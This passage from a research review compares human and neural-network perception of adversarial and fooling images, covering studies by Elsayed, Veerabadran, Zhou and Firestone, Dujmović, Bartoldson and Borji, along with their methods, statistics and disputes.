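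The researchers suggest that self-attention networks represent images more as people do, partly because they rely more on shape. These networks' perturbations did contain more edges, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. But this comparison lacked the control that made the cat-or-truck test convincing. Both perturbations aimed at the same class, so people would have produced the same result if they preferred whichever picture had more visible structure. The comparison does show that a network's perturbations can bias people even if its layout doesn't resemble that of the visual system.

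### Does the brain respond differently?

A perturbation could change brain activity without changing what a person reports. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, looked for such changes with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Fourteen people viewed 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects for 300 milliseconds each. Each picture appeared clean, with random noise, and with perturbations from two attacks on VGG19, a 2014 network. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 48/255 and made VGG19 label all 48 pictures "gibbon".

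Participants pressed a button whenever two pictures in a row both showed something animate or both showed something inanimate. Their accuracy was 97.5% on clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% under the two attacks, and 99.2% with random noise, and these four figures did not differ significantly. This is a rather coarse test of whether people saw a gibbon, because half of the pictures showed human or animal faces, and a participant who mistook one of those for a gibbon would still have answered correctly.

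To compare brains with the network, Han and colleagues measured how differently each brain region responded to the two pictures in every pair, did the same for the network's layers, and correlated the two sets of differences. In several visual regions, the brain's responses to attacked pictures correlated significantly with the network's responses to clean ones, but its responses to pictures with random noise did not. They suggest that early visual areas register adversarial noise in a distinctive way and that later processing corrects for it before it affects a person's judgment.

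That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The correlations were small and the brain recordings noisy. The brain's responses to clean pictures also did not correlate significantly with the network's, although one would most expect a match there. The correlation was significant for one type of noise and not for another, but this does not establish that the two differ. The researchers also matched the strength of the random noise to that of the attacks by eye, so the brain may have been responding to how visible the noise was rather than to its adversarial structure.

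Some engineers have assumed that small perturbations leave brain activity practically unchanged. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* defends a network using recordings of people viewing clean pictures, on the grounds that attacks at 2/255 are invisible. It supports that claim with measures of image quality rather than recordings of people viewing attacked pictures. The 52% result at the same perturbation size suggests that the brain's response does change, since people could not otherwise favour one version over the other, but the change may well be too small to matter for the defence.

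### Is a shared bias a shared weakness?

Elsayed and colleagues' brief-exposure experiment gives some support to the idea that people and networks share a weakness to adversarial images and differ only in degree, because the perturbations made people give wrong answers. They saw "remarkable similarities between failure cases of CNNs and human vision", where CNNs are convolutional networks. Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments with unlimited time establish that people and networks are both sensitive to faint patterns. They do not support a shared weakness in the same way, because people chose between two versions of the omelette picture and neither was a wrong answer. If one version does contain slightly more cat-like texture, a person who picks it when asked for the more cat-like picture is answering correctly. The network errs because it gives that faint texture more weight than the omelette,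 a difference that Veerabadran and colleagues themselves describe.

Even the sensitivity of people and networks to perturbations may overlap only slightly. Reznik and colleagues point out that a perturbation can transfer from a network to people because the two partly correspond, even if they draw the boundaries between categories in different places. Suppose a perturbation contains ten patterns that push a network towards "cat", and people respond to just one of them. On average, people will then be biased towards "cat" too, even though the other nine patterns don't affect them. An experiment that measures only the direction of the bias cannot distinguish this from a close match.

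Comparing the bias picture by picture is more informative. Veerabadran and colleagues correlated the strength of people's bias on each picture with that of a network they had not attacked, and obtained 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. These correlations are low for two systems that are supposed to share a weakness. But each picture had only about 24 human judgments, so chance alone typically shifts the share choosing either version by about ten percentage points, which is more than the effect itself. The true correlations must therefore be higher than the measured ones, but we can't tell how much higher without a human noise ceiling.

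The weak human response doesn't prove that people are immune to small perturbations. All of these attacks were built from the gradients of networks, and perturbations designed around human vision might affect people far more. Elsayed and colleagues left open whether people with time to look are more robust, perhaps because of feedback in the brain, or are just as vulnerable to perturbations that cannot be found using ordinary networks. Two papers give reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used robust models to find fairly small changes that strongly alter what people see, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people misread some attacked benchmark images.

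It is also unclear how dangerous the bias is in practice. Elsayed and colleagues worried that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues note that a weak effect on individuals could be reliable across a population, but they tested only object categories, such as cats and clocks. Their participants also compared two versions of a picture side by side with a particular category in mind, which people scrolling past a photograph do not do.

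The evidence for the bias comes largely from one group of researchers. The 2018 and 2023 papers share seven authors, and the first experiment in the 2023 paper is the 2018 one. As of December 2026, no independent replication from 2025 or 2026 is known. The closest related result is *L-WISE* (2024), which used robust models to alter pictures towards their correct class and found that people recognised them more accurately. That supports the idea that a model's gradients can carry information people use, but it doesn't repeat the test with standard networks and very small perturbations. The network designs named in the bias experiments date from 2021 or earlier. The 2026 user study used attacks on vision-language models, but it asked people only whether they could spot the perturbations, not whether the perturbations swayed their choices.

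## Can people guess what models see in meaningless images?

A person shown a slightly perturbed image of an omelette may lean slightly towards "cat" but still sees the omelette. Fooling images have no original object for people to recognize. Nguyen and colleagues called theirs "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they collected no human data.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people pick the network's label for meaningless adversarial images more often than they would by guessing. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed those data, ran five new experiments, and concluded that the agreement is weak and depends heavily on the images and the answer choices. The two groups largely agree on the numbers, but disagree about what to count and how much can be inferred about human and machine vision from above-chance agreement.

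### How the images evolve

For each label the network can assign, the evolutionary algorithm stores the image the network has so far given that label with the highest confidence, and replaces it whenever a random variation scores higher. No person judges the images, so the algorithm does not select for images that look right to people.

With direct encoding, the algorithm changes the pixel values, producing images that look like coloured television static. With indirect encoding, it changes a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce smooth curves, stripes and repeated shapes. One such image, labelled "baseball", has crossing red lines that resemble stitching. Another, labelled "bagel", is a round golden blob. Most of the evidence that people can guess a model's labels for fooling images comes from indirectly encoded ones.

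### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answer. They recruited 200 people online for each of seven experiments and 400 for the remaining one. They dropped anyone who failed to finish or typically answered in under a second, which left 1,595 of the 1,800 people.

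Four of the experiments used the same 48 indirectly encoded images, which had fooled AlexNet. In the simplest, participants saw AlexNet's label alongside a random label from another image in the set and guessed which one AlexNet had chosen. A harder version replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, so participants might have to choose between "bagel" and "pretzel" for the golden blob. The other two experiments showed all 48 labels at once. One asked participants to guess AlexNet's label, and the other asked which label they would pick themselves if they had to choose one.

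The remaining experiments used four other image sets. The first contained directly encoded images, which look like static. Participants saw eight at a time and picked the one that best matched a word such as "robin", with five photographs of robins for reference. For 100 altered handwritten digits, they guessed how the machine had classified each one, and the correct digit was not an option. The last two sets were 22 photographs with a patch of noise in one corner and 106 computer-rendered objects with a misleading surface texture, such as an orange that a classifier labeled a power drill. For each picture in these two sets, participants chose between two labels, both shown with example photographs.

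The table shows the shares of participants and of images above chance, which Zhou and Firestone emphasised, and the average agreement, which Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

| Images and answer options | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirectly encoded, network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
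| Indirectly encoded, network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Indirectly encoded, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Indirectly encoded, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images to choose from | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
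| Rendered objects, two labels | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a better guide to a machine's mistakes than researchers had assumed, and that people and machines use, or can use, at least some of the same image features to choose a label. The published abstract says that intuition "may be" a surprisingly reliable guide, whereas their 2018 draft said that it is. They do not claim that people recognise these pictures spontaneously, and they doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda image.

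They also conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance between adversarial images and their target class if the attack produces visible noise, the images still fool networks after a change of viewpoint and also fool other networks, and the network under attack recognises ordinary pictures as well as people do.

### Two ways to count the same answers

The share of participants who beat chance can be high even when their average agreement with the network is low. On the altered digits, 89% of participants did better than chance, but on average they matched the network on only 16% of the digits.

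Suppose 100 people each label 48 images, choosing from 48 labels each time. A person guessing at random would match the network's label on one image on average. If every person matches it on five, all 100 agree with the network more often than chance predicts, and a researcher can truthfully report 100% agreement among participants. But the average share of matching answers is 5 in 48, or 10.4%, so another researcher can truthfully report that people and the network disagree about 90% of the time.

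In the 48-label guessing task, 142 of 161 participants counted as above chance, but the average participant matched AlexNet on fewer than five images. Across both 48-label experiments, none of the 335 participants matched it on at least half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues add that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance. The count included everyone with two or more matches and half of those with exactly one. About 26% of people guessing at random would get two or more matches, and 37% would get exactly one.

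*eLife* published the reviews of Dujmović and colleagues' paper with their replies. It lists Firestone as a reviewer, and the longest review is evidently his, because it mentions a message that Nguyen sent to "us" about the 2019 paper. He uses an analogy to defend counting how many participants score above chance. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, even only a pound each, the claim that their diet is totally ineffective is false. Similarly, he argues, a high share of participants above chance refutes "totally unrecognizable", whatever the average agreement. He also notes that a result of 88% is slightly more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against one of 50%.

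An early draft of the critique reported that 57.8% of participants in the 48-label guessing task individually scored above chance on a statistical test, when luck alone would produce at most about 5%. People were clearly getting some information from the pictures. But a participant could pass such a test with four matches out of 48, so the figure does not support the phrase "surprisingly universal agreement", which Zhou and Firestone used for the 98% in their simplest experiment. The average score is more useful for judging whether a model matches people.

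### Recognising or ruling out?

How people reached their matches matters as much as how many they had. Someone who sees a bagel in the golden blob should choose "bagel" from a list of any length, while someone who sees only something round and golden can reject "pinwheel" but will struggle with a longer list.

The two-label and 48-label experiments used the same 48 images, so comparing them can help separate these possibilities. Suppose people either recognised the object or guessed blindly. Average agreement of 74.2% with two labels would then mean that they recognised about 48% of the images, while 10.1% with 48 labels would mean that they recognised about 8%. Because the images were the same, most of the agreement with two labels must have come from something less than recognising the object.

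Dujmović and colleagues ranked the 48 labels by how often people chose them for each image. AlexNet's label ranked ninth on average in the guessing task and tenth when people said what they saw. A label in ninth place is more popular than 39 of the other 47, so people will usually choose it over a single alternative drawn at random, even though they prefer eight other labels. AlexNet's label was the most popular choice for only about a quarter of the images in the guessing task and a fifth in the other task.

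Zhou and Firestone described the same data more favourably. In the guessing task, AlexNet's label was among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. Both descriptions are accurate, and they are consistent with people narrowing the options down to a few plausible labels without settling on one.

The images also differed greatly. One labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and it was the only one in the "What is this?" experiment for which a majority chose AlexNet's label. The "computer keyboard" has repeated rectangles, which fit a keyboard but also other things. Dujmović and colleagues report agreement at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. That count slightly understates agreement. Firestone points out that 39 of the 48 were numerically above chance, so 12 of the 21 were evidently above chance but not significantly.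 He also objects to the emphasis on the 48-label task, which he and Zhou had designed to be as hard as possible. Participants often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read all the labels, which would have lowered agreement even for images they could partly recognise. The critics reply that a long list comes closest to the network's own task, which is to choose among 1,000 labels.

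### Changing the answers on offer

Dujmović and colleagues tested the elimination idea directly by choosing wrong answers that were hard to eliminate. They showed 200 people ten of the 48 images, with four labels for each. Half of the participants saw AlexNet's label with three random ones. The other half saw it with three labels for things that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, one image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet calls it a volcano. The competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

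With random labels, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. With competing labels, they agreed 28.5% of the time, which is still significantly above chance, but only just. AlexNet had labeled the same images with more than 99% confidence, with all the competing labels available to it.

Firestone calls this almost "double-dipping", because the researchers have human eyes, and when they pick labels that seem to them to fit an image, other people will find those labels attractive too. He adds that his own experiment with the network's second choice had already shown that closer rivals reduce agreement, from 74.2% to 61.6%. He also says nobody had claimed that people would rank the network's label first out of 1,000.

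The critics concede that the double-dipping objection limits what the 28.5% agreement can prove, and they do not claim that agreement would be near chance if people could consider all 1,000 labels. But if an image contained enough information to identify a volcano, people would not find "table lamp" about as good an answer, however carefully someone had chosen that alternative. Unlike the network, people treated the network's label as roughly one of four equally good answers.

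The experiment also undermines Zhou and Firestone's claim, based on their second-choice test, that people pick up deeper features that separate the network's answer from close competitors. When a network assigns more than 99% confidence to one label, its second choice shares the remaining less than 1% with 998 others, so it may not seem like a close competitor to a person, although "pretzel" is a good alternative to "bagel". Using labels chosen for their resemblance to the picture made the test much harder, and most of the agreement between people and the network disappeared.

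### Changing the images

If a network had learned a humanlike idea of a penguin, people should be about equally good at labelling any image that the network confidently calls a penguin. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to pick the one most like the category and the one least like it. Another 200 people then labelled either the best or the worst images for the ten categories, choosing between the network's label and three random wrong ones. The network was equally confident about both sets, but people's agreement with it was well above the 25% expected by chance for the best images and significantly below 25% for the worst.

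In their reply to the reviewers, Dujmović and colleagues give the example of "tile roof", where people agreed with the network on 75% of trials for one image and about 17% for another.

Firestone replies that people had selected the worst images because they were illegible, so their illegibility is not a new finding. He and Zhou had used the images that Nguyen and colleagues displayed in their paper, without choosing among them, and had predicted that the algorithm would produce a mixture of legible and illegible images. He is right that the worst images don't show how legible a typical fooling image is. But the experiment does show that high agreement on one "tile roof" image is not evidence that people and the network share an idea of tile roofs.

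Another experiment varied both the encoding and the network's training data. Participants (198 after exclusions) saw ten images of each of four kinds and chose from ten labels, so guessing would produce 10% agreement. For images that had fooled a network trained on ImageNet, agreement was 26%. For images that had fooled a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, Dujmović and colleagues report 13.5% with indirect encoding and 10.4% with direct encoding. Only the 13.5% is significantly above chance, and that may be partly because people chose 0 and 1 more often than the other digits, whatever the image. Without the images labelled 0 or 1, the average falls to 10.2%.

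Firestone objected that researchers do not propose digit networks as models of human vision. He also pointed to an image labelled "lesser panda", an obscure name for an animal that ImageNet also calls the red panda. He predicted that people would have done better with the familiar name because the image has a red patch in the middle. The critics doubted that the obscure name was to blame, because agreement was also at or below chance for images with familiar labels such as "cheetah" and "golden retriever", and people surely know what a panda is. They added that if the familiar name did raise agreement, this would support their own view, since choosing "red panda" because of a red patch is the kind of superficial guess they had in mind.

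### Static that nobody could read

People most clearly failed to agree with the models on images that Dujmović and colleagues made themselves. They started with random pixels and applied repeated gradient steps until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident of a chosen class. Two hundred people then saw three of these images beside five photographs of the class and picked which of the three matched. For both networks, agreement was at the 33.3% expected from guessing, and it was not significantly higher for any single image.

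People had done better on static in the earlier study, scoring 29.0% against a chance level of 12.5%. But those eight images came from the evolutionary algorithm, and Zhou and Firestone note that each contains a small object, often near the centre, that is visible on a close look. Participants also improved from trial to trial, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that people can learn to read such images. Elimination could explain part of the improvement, since all eight images stayed on the screen and a person who had confidently used one for "robin" had fewer left to consider for "centipede". Images that look like static may or may not contain something people can use, depending on how they were made.

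Firestone accepts this experiment as a real case of chance-level agreement and calls it the critique's most interesting contribution. He attributes the result to the eye's limited ability to resolve fine detail. A network receives exact pixel values, but the eye blurs them, so the pattern that makes a network label static a "robin" may never reach the parts of the brain that recognise objects. This is an example of his wider distinction between performance and competence.

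The critics answer that the same algorithm produces both legible and illegible images, which would be odd if the network relied on invisibly fine detail only in the illegible ones. They add that networks also fail when an object's colours or pose change, which people see perfectly well. These are good arguments about other kinds of image, but they do not show that people can see the relevant pattern in gradient-made static. An experiment could settle this by generating the static with networks that have a layer imitating the retina, as Elsayed and colleagues did for their perturbations, and checking whether people then agree with the networks. Until then, the result is strong evidence that networks use information people do not, but weaker evidence about why.

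### Would another network do any better?

Two networks can also label an adversarial image differently, so a person disagreeing with one network does not by itself show that human vision is a different kind of system. After reviewers raised this point, Dujmović and colleagues added an experiment. From 10,000 evolved images, they selected 20 that at least nine out of ten networks labeled the same way with high confidence. Two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of such images.

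When the alternatives were random wrong labels, 100 participants chose the networks' labels well above the 25% chance level. When the alternatives were based on what 20 other people had said the images looked like, another 100 participants chose the networks' labels slightly but significantly less often than chance. People agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they weren't answering at random; the images suggested things to them, but usually not what the networks reported.

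Selection matters here too. One of the researchers first removed any images that plainly showed the labelled object, which is reasonable in a study of fooling images but lowers agreement. The competing labels began as people's own descriptions, so they were bound to be popular.

The result is relevant to Zhou and Firestone's conjecture, which covers only visible images that also fool other networks. The gradient-made static is not evidence against it, because nobody had shown that the static fooled other networks. The 20 shared images meet that condition. People found that these images resembled their target class when the alternatives were random labels, but not when the alternatives were plausible. The conjecture should be stated in terms of one of these comparisons.

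However, all ten networks had learned from ImageNet. The reviewers had asked how networks trained on separate image sets would do, but nobody ran that test. If such networks also disagreed about each other's fooling images, some of the gap between people and networks would come from the images they have seen rather than how they process them. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged this by adding visual experience to their list of possible causes.

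### Which claims survive

Some fooling images do mean something to people, and both sides accept this. Firestone quotes Nguyen as conceding that "totally unrecognizable" may have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues defend the original paper on the grounds that it said unrecognisable images could be produced, not that all its images were unrecognisable. The paper also noted that some became recognisable once the viewer knew the label. The gradient-made static supports the narrower claim that unrecognisable images can be produced.

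Zhou and Firestone's modest conclusion, that people can anticipate a network's labels better than chance, holds for all five of their image sets. Little evidence remains for their suggestion that people and networks share more than superficial features. The opposing claim, that people and networks classify images in fundamentally different ways, also goes beyond the data, because the two could disagree on images designed to exploit networks and still process ordinary photographs similarly.

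Zhou and Firestone also give a reply that does not depend on the level of agreement. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is a dog, but a standard classifier's output cannot make this distinction. The classifier must divide its confidence among its labels, and "bagel" may just be the best available fit for a golden blob. Softmax can then turn a modest lead in the underlying scores into near-certainty. If one label scores 12, the next scores 5 and the rest score far lower, softmax gives the first about 99.9%. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the same calculation, applied to participants' votes, could make people look just as confident.

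That may explain the network's confidence, but it cannot explain its choice of label. In the 48-label guessing task, people's most common choice differed from the network's label for three-quarters of the images, so a softmax over their votes would have made them look confident about a different answer.

None of the 13 experiments in the two papers measured whether people accept the network's label. All of them forced a choice, and participants could not answer that a picture showed nothing or rate how well a label fitted. To match people on such a picture, a model would probably have to report that the blob looks a little like a bagel but is not one, and testing that requires letting people reject every label. The same problem arises with controversial stimuli that look like nothing in particular.

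All the networks in both papers were convolutional and date from the 2010s or earlier. Neither group tested vision transformers or vision-language models. Many vision-language models can describe a picture in free text, so they could, in principle, answer that it shows only a pattern.

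## When do people fail on attacked images, and do models fail with them?

People also misread a photograph once an attack has changed it enough, and a model that matches them should fail on the same photographs. Researchers have tested this much less than whether models succeed where people do.

In results so far, people often fail on images that a very robust model gets wrong. But an attacker can also build images that people cannot recognise at all and that a model still labels correctly.

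### Images that defeat both

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied why nobody had solved robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as horse, dog and ship. Their best robust model correctly classified 93.68% of the clean test photographs and 73.71% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. It therefore misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs under attack.

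Three people, all members of the research group, classified the 2,629 attacked images and then the clean versions. They chose among the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They worked in batches of 100 at times that suited them, so brief viewing doesn't explain their errors. Their accuracy averaged 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and was at least 21% lower for each person.

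The researchers also tested GPT-4, a vision-language model, which classified 44% of the attacked images correctly. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They called the other 727 images invalid, meaning the picture no longer visibly shows the object named by its label.

For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, at least two of the three people gave the same wrong label as the robust model. The researchers call these images deceptive. If people had picked labels at random, such agreement would have occurred on only about 3% of images. So the attack had changed what the deceptive images showed to both people and the model, making a horse look like a dog, for example. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

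Such shared failures were still a minority. By the study's definition, people could still read 1,902 of the 2,629 images (72%) that the model got wrong. The study covers only the model's errors, so it has no attacked images that people misread and the model classified correctly. Error consistency can't be calculated without such images.

The robustness of the attacked model probably affects whether an attack fools people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks built against a robust network fool people more easily. Attacks on some ensembles that process a picture at several resolutions also change what people see.

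### How the human score was built

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, but their participants saw only about a quarter of it. The researchers assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model had got right, and added the average number that people got right among the rest:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The figure of 1,675 follows from the published total. It means that people were right on about 64% of the images they actually saw.

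This method guarantees that people score at least as well as the model, which by definition got none of the 2,629 images right. Someone choosing labels at random would get an estimated score of about 76%. People also make mistakes on photographs this small without an attack. If they would have misread 5% of the 7,371 images they never saw, their score would fall to about 86.8%.

The attack also isn't responsible for all of the human errors. People classified about 89% or 85% of the clean versions correctly, depending on whether the 25% drop is in percentage points or relative to the clean score. The attack therefore accounts for only about six of the 9.5 percentage points between the estimate and 100%. An image can count as invalid even if people couldn't read the clean version, so some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack.

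The images were also designed to fool one particular network, so the human figures measure how often the original object is still visible in them. According to a footnote in the paper, the figures don't represent how people would do against an attack aimed at people.

### Why 100% is the wrong target

If an attack makes a horse look like a dog, a model that answers "horse" is scored as correct on the benchmark but doesn't match people. For most of the 727 photographs, the 8/255 budget allows at least one version that people can no longer classify correctly, and a model with perfect robust accuracy would have to give that version its original label.

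Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. On the 9,273 that remain, their model scores 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The gap between them barely changes, going from 16.8 percentage points to 17.0. Invalid images therefore help explain why a score of 100% isn't achievable, but not why the model does worse than people. A fixed list of images to remove also might not work for other models, because an attack on a different model would alter the photographs differently and might make other ones invalid.

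The researchers also fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount and quality of its training data. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect data. This limit is close to the researchers' estimate of human accuracy, and they take the match as support for both figures. I would not put much weight on it, because their conversion from loss to accuracy gives a limit of about 90% with one formula and 87% with another, and the human figure depends on the 7,371 untested images. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as they used to train their best model.

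Models remain well below that limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, was 75.28%. The top model is a modified version of the same network, and *MeanSparse* (2024) describes how post-processing raised its score from 73.71% without retraining. All 98 models in that part of the ranking date from 2024 or earlier, so a better one may exist elsewhere. The top score is about 15 points below the human estimate, but that estimate comes from images that the unmodified network misclassified.

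### When the model stays right and people do not

Label-keeping large perturbations produce the reverse case. Borji's 2022 definition asks for an image on which a person's answer changes and the model's does not. A program can't consult a person at every step of an optimisation, so Borji replaced the human half of the definition with a distance:

D(x, x′) > ε_l and f(x′) = y

Here D is the distance between the clean image x and the altered image x′, ε_l is the smallest distance allowed, f(x′) is the model's answer, and y is the correct label.

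However, measuring the distance between an original image and its altered version is a poor substitute for testing people. Suppose distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Brightening every value in a dark photograph of a horse by 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a distance of 16, but people would still see the horse. In 2022, Borji put human accuracy on heavily altered digits at 0% without testing anybody.

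Borji's 2026 version of the attack uses this distance and repeats the following update, usually 60 times:

x′ₙ₊₁ = Π( clip( x′ₙ − α · gₙ ) )

The program starts from the clean image and computes g, the gradient of the loss for the correct label. It can also blend in gradients from earlier steps to help avoid getting stuck. It then moves the image a step of size α against the gradient, to raise the model's confidence in the correct label, and clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1. Finally, if the image is closer than ε_l to the clean image, Π pushes it back out to that distance, which is the opposite of the projection in projected gradient descent.

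Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, arrived at almost the same formulation and applied it to four ImageNet classifiers. They used a perturbation size of 80/255 on 1,000 photographs that all four had classified correctly. The attacked classifier still labelled 43.5% to 94.4% of the images correctly, depending on the classifier and the variant of the attack. The other three never recognised more than 3.8%. They suggest that such an image could pass as an authorised user in a face-recognition system, or hide a picture that only one network can recover. Nie and colleagues judged by eye that the images had become unreadable and ran no test with people.

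If a person cannot recognise one of these images and three of the four classifiers cannot either, the attacked classifier is the exception. The attack has found a pattern that this network associates with the right label and the others mostly do not. Whether other networks also fail depends on how complex the pictures are. In Borji's experiments, a second network kept the correct label for about 97% of attacked digits, 36% of CIFAR-10 images and 10% of ImageNet photographs.

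### What five people could read

Borji's 2026 study includes the first human data on these images, collected with a study kit that Borji has released. Five people viewed CIFAR-10 images made by attacking ResNet-18. They chose among the ten classes or pressed "Cannot tell", with no time limit. They also saw images with random noise, scaled to the same distance as the attack on that photograph. Nobody saw the same photograph at two strengths. The model's accuracy on the attacked images was 100% at every distance, partly because Borji kept only images on which the attack had preserved the label. But the attack succeeded almost every time, so this selection removed few images.

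| Distance from the clean image | People correct, attacked | "Cannot tell", attacked | People correct, random noise | Judgements of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 85% | 7% | – | 40 |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 73% | 16 |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% | 81% | 17 |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 50% | 19 |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 44% | 19 |
| 12 | 9% | 78% | 8% | 23 |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 5% | 12 |

At the two largest distances, people gave the correct label in only three of 35 judgements. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that people cannot read most of these images. If they could read half of them, a result this low would occur by chance about once in five million experiments. That calculation treats the judgements as independent. They are not quite independent, because each person made several, but the conclusion hardly depends on this assumption. People and the attacked model clearly differ at these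 distances.

The pilot shows little about where people begin to fail. At a distance of 8, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 16% to 58%, so the middle of the psychometric curve is largely unknown. The pilot also doesn't show whether people find attacked images harder or easier than noisy ones. They did better on attacked images at a distance of 5 and worse at 8, and the intervals overlap.

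People also gave too few wrong answers to compare with a model's. At the two largest distances, they pressed "Cannot tell" 28 times and named a wrong class for the horse only about four times. ResNet-18 could not decline to answer, which explains part of the difference, but it was also almost 100% confident of its label. A person who had to guess would presumably have reported low confidence.

### Networks standing in for people

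Because the pilot was so small, Borji mainly used other models as stand-ins for human viewers. The main one was VGG-11, a network trained separately from ResNet-18 and not used in the attack. Its accuracy fell from 93% on clean images to 48.5% at a distance of 16. A classifier trained only on outlines fell from 60% to 10.5%, about the same as guessing. CLIP, a model that links images with text, scored 24% at the largest distance.

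These figures show that other models stop recognising the object while ResNet-18's label stays the same. They don't measure human vision, and VGG-11 predicted human performance poorly where the pilot allows a comparison. At a distance of 16, VGG-11 recognised 48.5% of the attacked images, while the five participants recognised 8%. Forced guessing can explain only a small part of that difference.

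The comparison with random noise depends even more on the stand-in. At a distance of 5, VGG-11 recognised 80% of the attacked images but only 20% of those with matched noise. Borji concludes that the amount of change cannot explain the gap between ResNet-18 and the stand-in, because an equal amount of noise makes the stand-in fail more often. By this explanation, the attack must use part of its change to keep ResNet-18's label, so it destroys less of the object than noise that spreads in every direction.

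But people at the same distance scored 63% on attacked images and 50% on noise, a far smaller difference. VGG-11 appears to be much more sensitive to random noise than people are, so its result is weak evidence of which images people find harder. The control does suggest that people's failures need no special explanation, since a random change of the same size makes the object about as hard for them to recognise, but why ResNet-18 stays right still needs explaining.

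Borji attacked ResNet-152 on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes and used CLIP as a stand-in for people. At the largest distance, CLIP recognised 33% of the attacked images and 61% of those with matched noise. The attack therefore destroyed more of what CLIP uses than noise did, whereas on CIFAR-10 it destroyed less. The study has no human data to show which result people would resemble.

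Borji also tested an explanation based on shape. The attack on ResNet-18 had destroyed the original texture by a distance of 5 on one standard measure, but some outlines survived. If transformers rely more on shape than convolutional networks do, a vision transformer should recognise more of the attacked images than VGG-11 or ResNet-18 does. It recognised fewer, even after Borji allowed for its lower accuracy on clean pictures. However, the transformer was small, and the surviving outlines may have been too poor for any viewer, including people, to recognise the images.

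### Why the usual defences do not help

A system could avoid this failure by refusing to answer, as the participants did when they pressed "Cannot tell". Two common detectors, which use a network's final scores to flag unfamiliar pictures, caught none of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. The model also looked almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy, because the calculation still counts the original label as correct after the object has disappeared.

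A detector that compares a network's internal activity with its usual activity on clean photographs did much better. It caught every image made against ResNet-18, at a setting that also flagged about 5% of clean photographs. It caught at most half of the images made against the small vision transformer. Borji then added a penalty to the attack that kept the internal activity close to normal. Detection on ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 0%, while the attack still preserved the correct label at least 99% of the time. A second detector fitted to different photographs failed in the same way, so the attacker didn't need the exact detector.

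Defences against small perturbations did no better. Borji compressed the images, resized them at random, averaged the network's answers over noisy copies, and tried an adversarially trained model. At the largest distance, the attack preserved the correct label for 99% to 100% of images under compression, resizing and adversarial training, and for nearly all images under averaging. The adversarially trained model had 45% robust accuracy against an ordinary attack, compared with 0% for the undefended model, but this attack held it at its original label just as easily. This is unsurprising, since the objective of adversarial training covers only changes within the budget.

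Borji concludes that resistance to small perturbations is unrelated to resistance to these large ones. For the adversarially trained model, however, the attack counts as a success whenever the model keeps its label at the required distance, whether or not people can still recognise the picture. The images that deceived Bartoldson's participants show that an attack on a robust model can add visible features of the target class. An attack that pushes such a model towards "horse" might therefore leave a picture that still looks like a horse, and the model would then be right to keep its label. The five participants saw only images made against the undefended ResNet-18, so we cannot tell from their answers whether this happens.

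## Does adversarial training make models classify as people do?

Adversarial training brings models closer to people, but it does not make them classify images as people do. People's answers change far more when researchers alter a photograph using a robust model than when they use an ordinary one. But for many images that people classify consistently, robust models still give a different answer.

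### Changing people's answers with a robust model

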